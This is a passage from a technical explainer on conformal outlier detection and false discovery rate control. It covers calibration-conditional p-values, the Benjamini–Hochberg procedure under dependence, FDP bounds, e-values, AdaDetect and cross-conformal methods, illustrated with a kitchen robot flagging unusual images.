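The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart* (DKWM) version adds the same amount, $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, to every $i/n$. The *asymptotic* version adds a multiple of the standard error, $c\sqrt{i(n-i)}/(n\sqrt{n})$, which shrinks for small p-values. The factor $c$ is about 3 for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$ and grows extremely slowly with $n$. This version's guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinite data.

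The *Monte Carlo* version uses the smaller of the Simes and asymptotic bounds at each point. It then simulates many sets of uniform numbers to tune the asymptotic part until the chance of breaking any bound is at most $\delta$. This tuning restores the guarantee for finite samples and takes a few seconds even with 10,000 calibration scores.

The formulas give the following values for 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence. The last column shows the average false-alarm rate when the engineers flag anything with an adjusted p-value of at most 5%.

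| Version | A p-value of 0.001 becomes | A p-value of 0.025 becomes | Average rate at a level of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 3.3% |
| DKWM | 0.040 | 0.064 | 1.1% |
| Asymptotic | 0.004 | 0.040 | 3.3% |
| Monte Carlo | at most 0.0046 | at most 0.038 | at least 3.3% |

Bates and colleagues put the first DKWM value above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.040. With DKWM, a robot working at the 1% level could never raise an alarm. If the engineers had fixed a single threshold in advance, the Beta distribution would have adjusted 0.025 to only 0.031 and left an average rate of 4.1%. About half of the loss under Simes therefore comes from covering all thresholds together.

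The ranking changes as the calibration set grows. The average rate under the asymptotic version approaches 5%, and the rate under DKWM does too, but more slowly. The average rate under Simes never exceeds about 3.75%. The Monte Carlo version follows the asymptotic one for large $n$ and keeps the advantage of Simes for very small p-values, which makes it the best general choice of the four.

The same bounds also apply to raw scores. They give an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold at once, so the engineers can look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

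### What the stronger guarantee costs

Bates and colleagues tested both kinds of p-value by simulating 100 practitioners. Each had their own 1,000 training and 1,000 calibration observations in 50 dimensions, and used them to look for outliers in 100 test sets of 1,000 observations, 10% of which were outliers. The practitioners applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, aiming to keep the false discovery rate below 10%.

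With ordinary p-values, the average false-alarm rate across all 100 practitioners was below 10%, as the theory requires, but more than a tenth of them exceeded that limit. With p-values adjusted for 90% confidence, at least 90% of the practitioners stayed within the limit, but they caught somewhat fewer outliers. Ordinary p-values kept at least 90% of practitioners within the limit only when the calibration sets were very large.

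The loss was much less even on real data. The next experiment used seven standard data sets, a detector known as an isolation forest, and the Monte Carlo adjustment. Random splits of each data set played the part of different practitioners, with between about 1,100 and 2,000 calibration scores each, and the limit on the false discovery rate was 20%. These are the results for five of the data sets:

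| Data set | False discovery rate at the 90th percentile of practitioners, ordinary | Same, adjusted | Outliers caught, ordinary | Same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

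On the other two data sets, the detector caught hardly any outliers with either kind of p-value.

On the shuttle data, the stronger guarantee eliminated almost no detections. On the digits, it eliminated more than three quarters of them, and the average false discovery rate fell to 5%, far below the 20% that the practitioners had been willing to accept. The adjustment has to allow for unlucky calibration sets, so practitioners with ordinary ones lose detections for protection they didn't need. It also inflates the smallest p-values by the largest factor, 4.6 in the Simes example above, which probably hurts most when a detector separates only a few outliers clearly from the rest.

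The adjustment reduced power less when Bates and colleagues combined the p-values of ten observations into one test. With a limit of 10%, power fell from 97% to 81% on the digits, but still fell from 60% to 33% on the mammography data.

### Why exchangeable data are not enough

An engineer has a fixed pool of 100 ordinary images, all with different scores. She draws 99 at random for calibration, and the robot then sees the one that is left. The 100 images are exchangeable, so at a level of 5% the false-alarm rate over all draws is exactly 5%. But the calibration set determines which image is left, and the robot flags that image only if it has one of the five highest scores. The realised rate is therefore 100% for 5% of the calibration sets and zero for the others. A pool of a million images would give the same two values, so more calibration data would not bring the realised rate closer to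 5%.

The Beta distribution fails here because each draw from the pool changes what is left. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore switch from exchangeable to i.i.d. data when they derive it, and the adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues need independence for the same reason. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives the same warning about guarantees for rules that decide when to intervene in an agent's work. The pool of 100 images is a counterexample to the version of the Beta law in *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026), which assumes only that the calibration data are exchangeable with one future observation.

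Part of the result still holds under a stronger form of exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) assumes that the calibration data and all future data form one infinite exchangeable sequence, and proves that the long-run share of inliers flagged then follows the same Beta distribution. This follows from de Finetti's theorem, by which the data are independent once the source is fixed. A robot that stays in one randomly chosen kitchen meets the assumption if its evenings there are independent of each other. The 59 inliers in the minimum-sample formula then have to come from 59 different evenings, not from 59 frames of the same evening.

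## Testing many points and limiting the share of false discoveries

Suppose the company also reviews its robots in batches. Every night it collects one image from each of 1,000 kitchens and computes a p-value for each image, using a single calibration set of images from other, ordinary kitchens. A technician then looks at every flagged image. The false-alarm rate is the probability that an ordinary image gets flagged, but she would rather know how many of the flagged images are ordinary.

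If a rule flags $R$ images and $V$ of them are inliers, the false discovery proportion (FDP) and the false discovery rate (FDR) are

$$\text{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}, \qquad \text{FDR} = E[\text{FDP}].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP zero when the rule flags nothing. The FDR is the average of the FDP over new draws of both the calibration set and the batch.

A limit on the false-alarm rate does not limit the FDR, because the share of false flags also depends on how common outliers are. These are the average results for a detector that flags 5% of inliers and 80% of outliers:

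| Outliers among 1,000 images | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| 100 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 86% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.8 | 98% |

The row with 10 outliers is the example from the first section. A stricter cutoff would help, but the engineers can't tell how strict to make it without knowing how many outliers there are.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

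The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) avoids this problem by using the batch's p-values to choose the cutoff. *Multiple testing* (2026) calls it by far the most popular way to control the FDR. For $m$ p-values and a level $\alpha$, it works as follows.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $i\alpha/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which the p-value is at or below this cutoff, and call it $k$.
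4. Flag the observations with the $k$ smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its cutoff, flag nothing.

Take five images with p-values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, and a level of 10%.

| Position | P-value | Cutoff | At or below the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | No |

The largest position that passes is 3, so BH flags three images. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false flag, would use a cutoff of 0.10/5 = 0.02 for every image and flag two.

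Step 3 uses the largest position that passes, even if smaller ones fail. If the three smallest p-values had been 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, the first two would have exceeded their cutoffs of 0.02 and 0.04. But the third would have equaled its cutoff of 0.06, so BH would have flagged all three.

BH bases its cutoffs on a rough estimate of the FDP. A cutoff of $t$ flags at most about $mt$ inliers on average, so if the rule flags $R$ images, the share of false flags is roughly $mt/R$ or less. BH uses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$. In the example, a cutoff of 0.06 gives an estimate of 5 × 0.06/3 = 0.10.

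Whether BH flags an image therefore depends on the rest of the batch. In the example, BH flags an image with a p-value of 0.03, but it would not if the other four p-values were all above 0.10. BH also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. That suits a nightly review, but a robot that must decide immediately whether to stop needs a version that handles p-values as they arrive, which belongs with the methods for accumulating evidence during a run.

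Benjamini and Hochberg proved in 1995 that, if the inliers' p-values are independent, the FDR is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of inliers in the batch. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent.

### How a shared calibration set makes p-values dependent

The dependence is easiest to see with a single calibration score and two new inliers, where each conformal p-value can only be 1/2 or 1. The three scores are equally likely to come in any order. The calibration score is therefore the lowest with probability 1/3, which makes both p-values 1/2, and the highest with probability 1/3, which makes both 1. The p-values differ only when it falls in the middle. They are equal two thirds of the time, whereas independent ones would be equal half the time, and their correlation is 1/3.

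Bates and colleagues prove that, without ties, the correlation between two inliers' p-values is exactly $1/(n+2)$ for $n$ calibration scores. Any transformation of the p-values, such as taking logarithms, leaves this correlation unchanged. With 99 calibration images, the correlation is about 1%.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) shows that the inliers' p-values have the same joint distribution as draws from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with $n+1$ balls, each marked with a different possible p-value. Each drawn ball is returned with another of the same value, so values that have already come up become more likely. With 99 calibration scores, the second p-value repeats the first with probability 2/101, compared with 1/100 if the p-values were independent. The result holds for any detector and any distribution of images, provided the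 scores are exchangeable and have no ties.

### Fisher's combination test

Sometimes the engineers only want to know whether a batch contains any outliers at all. Fisher's combination test adds up the evidence from all $m$ p-values by computing

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i,$$

which is large when many p-values are small. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the sum would follow a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, so a 5% test rejects when the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution.

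The correlation of $1/(n+2)$ is small, but it applies to every pair of p-values, and a batch of 1,000 contains almost half a million pairs. Together, these correlations multiply the variance of the sum by $1 + (m-1)/(n+2)$, or about $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma = m/n$. With three times as many test points as calibration points, the variance is about four times as large and the standard deviation twice as large, so the cutoff lies only 0.82 standard deviations above the average instead of the intended 1.645. Bates and colleagues prove that, as both sets grow in this proportion, the test's error rate tends to 20.5% instead of 5%. As $\gamma$ increases, the limit approaches 50%.

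The 20.5% is again an average over calibration sets. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the limiting error rate is at least 71.7%. Someone using one of these sets would wrongly conclude on most nights that the batch contained an outlier.

Raising the cutoff repairs the test. With no outliers, the sum averages about $2m$, and the correct cutoff is $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ times as far above $2m$ as the chi-square cutoff, or twice as far when $\gamma = 3$. Keeping the error rate at or below 5% for 90% of calibration sets takes a cutoff about 2.35 times as far above $2m$. Dividing the whole sum by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ instead would be too cautious, because that shrinks its average as well as its spread.

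The problem is slight when the batch is much smaller than the calibration set. For ten test points and 1,000 calibration points, the limiting formula gives an average error rate of 5.1%. Fisher's test was therefore a reasonable way to combine ten observations at a time in the previous section's experiments, though one calibration set in ten would still have an error rate above about 6.5%.

### Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works

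BH tolerates this dependence because all of it runs in one direction. The condition it needs is positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the inliers. A set $A$ of possible p-value lists is increasing if raising any of the p-values in a list never takes the list out of $A$. "All the p-values are above 0.2" describes one such set. The p-values are PRDS if, for every inlier $i$ and every increasing set $A$,

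$$P\big((p_1, \ldots, p_m) \in A \mid p_i = x\big) \ \text{never decreases as } x \text{ increases.}$$

In words, learning that one inlier's p-value is higher never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely.

Bates and colleagues prove this for conformal p-values in two steps. First, higher calibration scores mean higher p-values for every new image, because more calibration scores then equal or exceed the image's own. Second, a higher p-value for one inlier is a sign of higher calibration scores. Suppose an inlier and three calibration images have the scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, and we don't know which score is the inlier's. If the inlier's p-value is 1/4, its score is 9, and the calibration scores are 7, 4 and 2. If its p-value is 1, its score is 2, and the calibration scores are 9, 7 and 4. Another image that scores 5 gets a p-value of 2/4 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. The argument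 works for any four scores because an inlier's rank is statistically independent of the set of pooled scores.

Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that BH keeps its guarantee under PRDS, so for conformal p-values

$$\text{FDR} \le \pi_0\alpha \le \alpha.$$

The inliers must be independent of each other and of the reference data, but the outliers may depend on one another. The guarantee still holds, for example, if the same fault causes 20 kitchens to send strange images at once. It also allows tied scores. Deng and Fu prove that smoothed p-values are PRDS with any pattern of ties if each test has its own independent random draw and the calibration and inlier scores are jointly exchangeable given the outliers' scores. P-values that weight the calibration data to correct for a shift need a separate proof.

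Without PRDS, the engineers would have to use the version of BH that Benjamini and Yekutieli designed for arbitrary dependence. It divides the level by $1 + 1/2 + \ldots + 1/m$, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests, so a level of 10% becomes 1.3%.

### Storey's correction

BH keeps the FDR below $\pi_0\alpha$, so if 30% of a batch are outliers, a level of 10% really limits the FDR to 7%. The engineers could use a level of $\alpha/\pi_0$ if they knew $\pi_0$. Storey's correction estimates it from the large p-values:

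$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_i \ge \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

Few outliers have p-values above a cutoff $\lambda$ such as 0.5, while about half of the inliers do. If 400 of 1,000 p-values are at least 0.5, the estimated share of inliers is $\hat\pi_0$ = 401/500 = 0.80, and BH can be run at a level of 12.5% instead of 10%.

For PRDS p-values in general, the FDR can then exceed $\alpha$, but Bates and colleagues prove that it can't for conformal p-values when the scores have no ties and $\lambda$ is a multiple of $1/(n+1)$. Their proof uses PRDS and the fact that a conformal p-value is never below $1/(n+1)$. The real-data experiments of the previous section used this correction with a limit of 20%. With ordinary p-values, the average FDR on the five data sets in the table was between 18.7% and 20.2%. The correction has little effect on the kitchen images, where outliers are rare. If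 1% of the images are outliers, even knowing $\pi_0$ exactly would raise the level only from 10% to 10.1%.

### The smallest number of flags

The lower limit on conformal p-values matters much more here than in a single test. BH can flag $k$ images only if the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. Since no p-value is below $1/(n+1)$, this requires

$$k \ge \frac{m}{(n+1)\,\alpha}.$$

With 99 calibration images, 1,000 tests and a level of 10%, the right-hand side is 1,000/(100 × 0.1) = 100. BH therefore flags either nothing or at least 100 images. Suppose the batch contains ten outliers and the detector ranks all of them above every calibration image. On average, about ten inliers will also score above every calibration image, so about 20 images will have a p-value of 0.01. Because 20 is far below 100, BH will most likely flag nothing, however good the detector is.

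| Calibration images | Fewest images BH can flag, with 1,000 tests and a level of 10% |
|---|---|
| 99 | 100 |
| 999 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 1 |

The calibration-conditional p-values of the previous section raise these minimums further. With 999 calibration images and 90% confidence, the Simes adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by about 4.6, so the fewest images BH can flag, if it flags any, rises from 10 to 46.

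Smoothing removes the lower limit on p-values but helps little here. If a lone outlier scores above all 99 calibration images, BH can flag it only if its smoothed p-value is at most 0.0001, which happens one time in 100.

### Bounding the share of false flags in one batch

An FDR of 10% is an average over batches, and the FDP of any one batch can be far from 10%. On a night without outliers, every flag is false, so the FDP is 1 if BH flags anything and 0 otherwise. The FDR is then the probability that BH flags anything. If every night were like this, every image the technician inspected would be ordinary, even though BH kept the FDR below 10%. With 99 calibration images, she would also get at least 100 false flags on each night that BH flagged anything.

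A bound on the FDP of the batch in hand would be more useful to her. Gazin and colleagues derive one from the joint distribution of the p-values. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every cutoff $t$ at once,

$$\text{FDP}(t) \le \frac{m\,(t + \lambda)}{R(t)},$$

where $R(t)$ is the number of images with p-values of at most $t$, if there are any. (Their version is slightly tighter because it rounds $t$ down to a possible p-value.) The margin $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with Storey's, depends only on $n$, $m$ and $\delta$. Because the bound holds for all cutoffs together, the engineers can look at the data first and choose the cutoff afterwards.

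For 1,000 calibration images, 1,000 test images and 90% confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 0.062. At a cutoff of 0.01, the bound allows for about 72 false flags, although the average number is at most 10. If the rule flags 100 images, the engineers can say with 90% confidence only that at most about 72% of the flags are false.

The bound is this loose because it uses the same margin at every cutoff, even though the number of inliers below the cutoff varies less when the cutoff is small. In a batch of 1,000 inliers, the number with p-values of at most 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 22, so a margin of 62 images is reasonable. At a cutoff of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 4.4, and the margin is 14 times as large.

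Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, use simulation to fit the margin to the variation. This is possible because the inliers' p-values have the same joint distribution whatever the data.

1. Draw $n+m$ uniform random numbers, treat the first $n$ as calibration scores, and compute smoothed p-values for the other $m$.
2. At each cutoff $t$ between 0.01 and 0.99, measure how far the share of p-values at or below $t$ exceeds $t$, and divide by $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$. Record the largest result.
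3. Repeat many times and take roughly the 90th percentile of the recorded values, $\hat T$.
4. Replace $t + \lambda$ in the bound with $t + \hat T\sqrt{t(1-t)}$. Below 0.01, use the value at 0.01.

The margin now shrinks for small cutoffs, which are the ones that matter in outlier detection. With a slightly conservative percentile, the guarantee is exact for any number of simulations. It still holds when outliers are present, because replacing their p-values with imaginary inlier ones can only increase the number of false flags.

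Song and colleagues then tighten the bound in two ways. The first relies on the fact that loosening the cutoff can't add more false flags than total flags. If at most 15 of the first 80 flags are false, at most 25 of the first 90 are. The second, adapted from Gazin and colleagues, uses the number of large p-values to limit how many inliers the batch can contain. In simulations with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test points, 10% of them outliers, the final bound stayed above the true FDP at every cutoff in 96 of 100 repetitions, against a target of 90. It was substantially tighter than the bound of Gazin and colleagues in all the settings they compared. Song and colleagues acknowledge that because the bound covers every cutoff, it can be conservative at any single one, such as the cutoff that BH chooses.

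Both bounds need only exchangeable scores, whereas the calibration-conditional guarantees of the previous section needed independent data. The bounds can assume less because their 90% confidence is over random draws of both the calibration set and the batch. A company that reuses one calibration set every night should therefore not expect the bound to hold on nine nights out of ten, because an unlucky set could make it fail much more often.

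### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Suppose BH at a level of 5% flags only three images, and the technician has time for 50. If the engineers raise the level until BH flags enough images, and then report the final level as the FDR, they may understate the share of false discoveries. Song and colleagues tested this on a drug-discovery task, choosing pairs of drugs and targets likely to bind strongly. They started at 5% and raised the level in steps of 5 percentage points until BH selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final level understated the true FDP, while their own bound stayed above it.

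An analyst who tests a single inlier and picks the level after seeing its p-value can always flag it. With one test, BH flags the image whenever its p-value is at most the level, so the analyst can report the p-value itself as the level. The FDP is then always 1. If the level were fixed in advance, the ratio of the FDP to the level would average at most 1. With 99 calibration scores, this analyst's ratio averages $1 + 1/2 + \ldots + 1/100$, or about 5.2, and with a continuous p-value the average is infinite. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) makes the general point that picking the best level for a fixed-level procedure can inflate this ratio without limit.

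Some choices are safe, however. *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) proves that, for PRDS p-values, ordinary BH may use a level $\hat\alpha$ that depends on the data, provided that $\hat\alpha$ never rises when a p-value rises. The guarantee then becomes

$$E\left[\frac{\text{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le \pi_0.$$

The engineers may therefore raise the level on nights when the evidence is strong. Raising it because the p-values are disappointingly large, as in the drug experiment, breaks the condition.

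E-values, which average at most one for an inlier and count as evidence of an outlier when they are large, allow more freedom. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, divide the new score by the average of all $n+1$ scores, including the new one. This works for nonnegative scores and, unlike a p-value, depends on their size as well as their order. If the engineers flag the $k$ largest of $m$ e-values, and the smallest of these is $e_{(k)}$, the level to report is

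$$\hat\alpha = \frac{m}{k\,e_{(k)}}.$$

For e-values of 40, 20, 10, 1 and 0.5, flagging the first two gives a level of 5/(2 × 20) = 12.5%, and flagging three gives 16.7%. Flagging four gives 125%, which is too high to be a useful bound. The engineers can look at all these options and choose any $k$ with a level below 100%.

The ratio of the FDP to the reported level still averages at most 1. Each false flag adds $1/k$ to the FDP. Dividing by $\hat\alpha$ gives $e_{(k)}/m$, which is at most the flagged image's own e-value divided by $m$. So whichever $k$ the engineers choose, the ratio is at most the sum of all the inliers' e-values divided by $m$, and this bound averages at most 1. Zhu and Simeone developed the method for selecting candidates whose unseen outcomes are likely to be good enough, as in drug screening, but this proof requires only valid e-values.

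*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) extends the same freedom to a wider family of procedures and lets researchers switch from one error rate to another after seeing the data. It also warns that some rules for converting p-values into e-values contain their own level, which must be fixed in advance or the results are no longer e-values.

A guarantee about the average ratio also does not imply that the FDR is at most the average reported level. *The stable false discovery rate* gives a formula for a case where the FDR is higher, and a single inlier with a uniform p-value can reproduce it. Suppose an analyst uses a level of 10% if the p-value is at most 0.10 and a level of 1% otherwise. She flags the inlier 10% of the time, so the FDR is 10% and the ratio averages 1. But her average level is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH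 procedure* (2026) treats the two guarantees as separate requirements, and its most obvious method for keeping the FDR at or below the average level starts by fixing a reference level before anyone sees the data.

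## Detection power: the choice of score and the reuse of data

The detector ranks the images, and BH sets how many from the top of the ranking the technician will see. Even the random-number detector from the earlier sections satisfies the FDR guarantee, because BH flags nothing in most of its batches.

Calibration cannot correct a bad ranking, because the p-value depends only on the order of the scores. If the cat scores lower than an ordinary plate, no calibration set will give the cat the smaller p-value.

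Suppose a detector extracts 100 measurements from each image. In ordinary images, the measurements are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. One kind of outlier raises five of them by one standard deviation each. An image could be scored by its distance from the average ordinary image or by the sum of those five measurements. With plenty of calibration data and a level of 5%, both scores have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the distance detects about 10% of these outliers and the sum about 72%.

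No score could do better than the sum here. In *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a given ratio of expected false flags to expected flags, the score that catches the most outliers is the outliers' probability density divided by the inliers', or any increasing function of it. But the engineers don't know which five measurements to add up, and they can't learn this from a detector trained only on ordinary images.

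### Learning the score from the new batch

The night's batch does contain that information, although nobody has labelled the outliers in it. Marandon and colleagues extract it with a method they call AdaDetect:

1. Split the reference data into a training set and a calibration set, as before.
2. Mix the calibration images with the new batch.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training images from the mixture.
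4. Score each image in the mixture by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the mixture.
5. Rank each new score among the calibration scores, and apply BH to the p-values.

The classifier cannot separate the ordinary images on one side from those on the other, but it can learn whatever sets the outliers apart, because they are only in the mixture.

The score is not the probability that an image is an outlier. Let the training set have $k$ images, the calibration set $\ell$, and the batch $m_0$ inliers and $m_1$ outliers, and let $\rho$ be the density ratio at a given image. An ideal classifier then gives the image the score

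$$\frac{\ell + m_0 + m_1\rho}{k + \ell + m_0 + m_1\rho}.$$

With 4,000 training images, 1,000 calibration images and a batch of 900 inliers and 100 outliers, an image with $\rho = 0$ scores 0.32 and one with $\rho = 100$ scores 0.75. If these images come from the batch, their true probabilities of being outliers are 0 and 92%. The scores differ from these probabilities, but they increase with $\rho$, and only the order matters, so the score is as good as $\rho$ itself. The training objective does affect the order. Marandon and colleagues recommend cross-entropy, which leads to the formula above, over the hinge loss, whose ideal solution only indicates which side of a boundary an image is on and so doesn't preserve the order.

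Training on the calibration and test data is safe here, even though the split was meant to prevent it, because the classifier receives the calibration images and the new images as one unordered set. It cannot treat an ordinary new image differently from a calibration image, so their scores are still exchangeable, given the outliers. Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values are then PRDS if there are no ties, so BH keeps its guarantee however bad the classifier is.

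This symmetry is easy to lose by accident. In an astronomical example, Marandon and colleagues subtract the average of the reference stars from every star before scoring it, which they describe as close to current practice. That average depends on the reference stars but not on the new ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

They tested AdaDetect on six data sets with 5,000 reference observations and batches of 1,000, of which 10% were outliers. The limit on the FDR was 10%, and every method in the table kept to it. These are the average shares of outliers caught over 100 runs:

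| Data set | Isolation forest trained on inliers only | AdaDetect with a random forest | AdaDetect with a support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% | 52% |

In the digits task of finding 9s among 4s, AdaDetect with a convolutional neural network detected 93% of the 9s. The same kind of network trained only on 4s detected 3%, so the gain came from the comparison with the batch rather than the network.

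An outlier share of 10% is high. In the company's nightly review, ten outliers among 1,000 images would give the classifier very little to learn from, and Marandon and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained only on inliers may do better in such cases. The robot in the kitchen cannot use AdaDetect when it has to decide about a single image. The calibration-conditional adjustments described earlier don't automatically apply to AdaDetect, because they assume a score fixed before anyone used the calibration data.

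### Why picking the best detector breaks the guarantee

No classifier performs best in every row of the table, so the engineers will want to try several. Suppose they train ten copies of a detector that differ only in their random seeds, and calibrate each on the same 99 images. They then keep the copy with the lowest threshold, hoping to catch more outliers, but that copy probably fits the calibration images better than it fits new ones.

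If the copies' scores for ordinary images are independent and have the same distribution, the realised false-alarm rate is the largest of ten draws from the Beta(5, 95) distribution. It averages about 9% instead of 5%, and about 12% with 100 copies. Real copies would give correlated scores, so the excess would be smaller.

Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, simulated an analyst who computes p-values with up to 100 models and reports the results of whichever model flags the most test points. At a level of 10%, this analyst flagged more than 10% of the inliers.

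Choosing the detector on data outside the calibration and test sets is always safe, but it uses up data. The alternative is to choose the detector without using which image is new. Liang and colleagues pool the new image with the calibration images and compare the pool with a set of labelled outliers. For each candidate detector, they measure the gap between the median scores of the outliers and the pool, and they keep the detector with the largest gap. Swapping the new image with a calibration image can't change this choice, so the ranking argument for a single p-value still holds, no matter how many candidates there are.

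The labelled outliers also show when a detector's scores run in the wrong direction. In one simulation with 1,000 features, all six detectors trained only on inliers gave the outliers less extreme scores than the inliers. The best of them had no power, even though it separated the two groups. Liang and colleagues' procedure can detect this and reverse the sign of the score.

AdaDetect's version of symmetric selection needs no labels. The engineers run each candidate on a practice problem, with the whole mixture as the batch and some of the training images as the calibration set, and keep the candidate that makes the most discoveries. For neural networks, this selection raised the share of outliers caught from 52% to 74% on KDDCup99 but lowered it from 80% to 76% on the credit card data.

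### Using known outliers

The company may already have photographs of past intrusions, such as pets and toys. It could use them to train an ordinary two-class classifier on inliers and outliers, then calibrate the classifier on held-out inliers. This is valid, but Liang and colleagues found that it can work badly when the labelled outliers are few and the data have many dimensions, sometimes worse than a detector that ignores the outliers.

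Their integrative p-values combine the two sources of evidence. The engineers train one detector on inliers and another on outliers, and hold back some of each for calibration. For any image $x$, let $p_0(x)$ be its conformal p-value among the inliers and $p_1(x)$ its conformal p-value among the known outliers. The ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}$$

is small when an image looks unlike the inliers and like the known outliers. The ratio is not a p-value, because both parts depend on the same image. Liang and colleagues therefore use it as a new score. They compute it for every calibration inlier as well, and rank:

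$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : r(X_i) \le r(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1}.$$

To keep the symmetry, each calibration image gets its $p_0$ from its rank in a pool that includes the new image.

Suppose the cat, with $p_0 = 0.04$, is fairly typical of the known outliers, with $p_1 = 0.50$. Its ratio is 0.08. If only one of the 99 calibration images has a ratio that low, the cat's integrative p-value is 0.02. An unfamiliar casserole dish might also have $p_0 = 0.04$ but resemble none of the known outliers, with $p_1 = 0.05$. Its ratio is 0.8, and if 11 calibration images have ratios at or below that, its p-value rises to 0.12. Using the known outliers therefore helps the robot detect similar outliers but makes it less likely to detect new kinds.

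The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the labelled outliers being correct, so even if all of them were mislabelled, only the power would suffer. Liang and colleagues' large-sample analysis gives a rough test of whether the weighting helps. With $n_1$ outliers held back for calibration, the average $p_1$ of an inlier should be below $1/(1 + 1/2 + \ldots + 1/(n_1+1))$. For 19 outliers, this limit is 0.28, whereas an uninformative outlier detector gives an average of about 0.5.

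Their largest experiment with real data used a collection of 50,000 images, with hamsters and guinea pigs as the inliers and eight other kinds of animal as the outliers. It compared integrative p-values, which were based on a choice among 12 models, with two imaginary "oracles". One oracle always used the most powerful one-class model, and the other always used the most powerful two-class model. Each oracle did poorly in some settings, while the integrative p-values had relatively high power in all of them and sometimes beat both oracles. On medical data about thyroid disease, however, the two-class oracle did better than the integrative p-values.

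BH has no proven guarantee here. Each new image joins its own pool, so different images effectively get different score functions, and the p-values may not be PRDS. BH still kept the false discovery rate within its limit in all the experiments. To get a proven guarantee, Liang and colleagues use conditional calibration, which gives each image its own cutoff and, if the results are inconsistent, discards some of the flags at random. It reuses the scores already computed, so it adds little computation, but it sometimes catches fewer outliers than BH.

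### Training and calibrating on the same images

Labelled outliers may not exist, and ordinary images may be scarce too. If the engineers have 200 reference images and split them in half, the detector learns from 100 and no p-value can be below 1/101. Cross-conformal detectors use every image for both purposes. The engineers divide the 200 images into ten folds of 20 and train ten detectors, each on the 180 images outside one fold. They compare the new image with each reference image using the detector that did not train on that reference image. Then

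$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : s_{k(i)}(X_i) \ge s_{k(i)}(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_{k(i)}$ is the detector trained without the fold that contains image $i$. The smallest possible p-value is now 1/201.

Leave-one-out detectors use one fold per image, which requires training 200 models. Bootstrap detectors train each model on a random sample drawn with replacement, and score each reference image with the models whose samples did not include it. A sample the same size as the reference set leaves out any given image about 37% of the time, so if 100 models are trained, about 37 of them can score each image.

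The weak point is that every reference image helped to train nine of the ten detectors, while the new image helped to train none. Each fold alone would give a valid split p-value, and the cross-conformal p-value is nearly the average of these ten. An average of valid p-values need not be valid, but twice the average always is, however the p-values depend on each other. With $K$ folds, it follows that the false-alarm rate is at most

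$$2\alpha + \frac{2(1-\alpha)(K-1)}{n+K}.$$

With ten folds and a level of 5%, this worst-case rate is 18% for 200 reference images and 12% for 1,000. The actual rate is usually much closer to 5%, but an engineer who has promised 5% cannot prove that the detector meets it.

Hennhöfer and colleagues compared these methods with the ordinary split on the shuttle data, using 250 to 1,000 reference observations. They attribute the differences in power to the size of the calibration set. With 250 observations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/126 for the split and 1/251 for the other methods. The other methods' advantage shrinks when data are plentiful. In another example on the same data, an ordinary split with 1,000 calibration observations caught 99% of the outliers.

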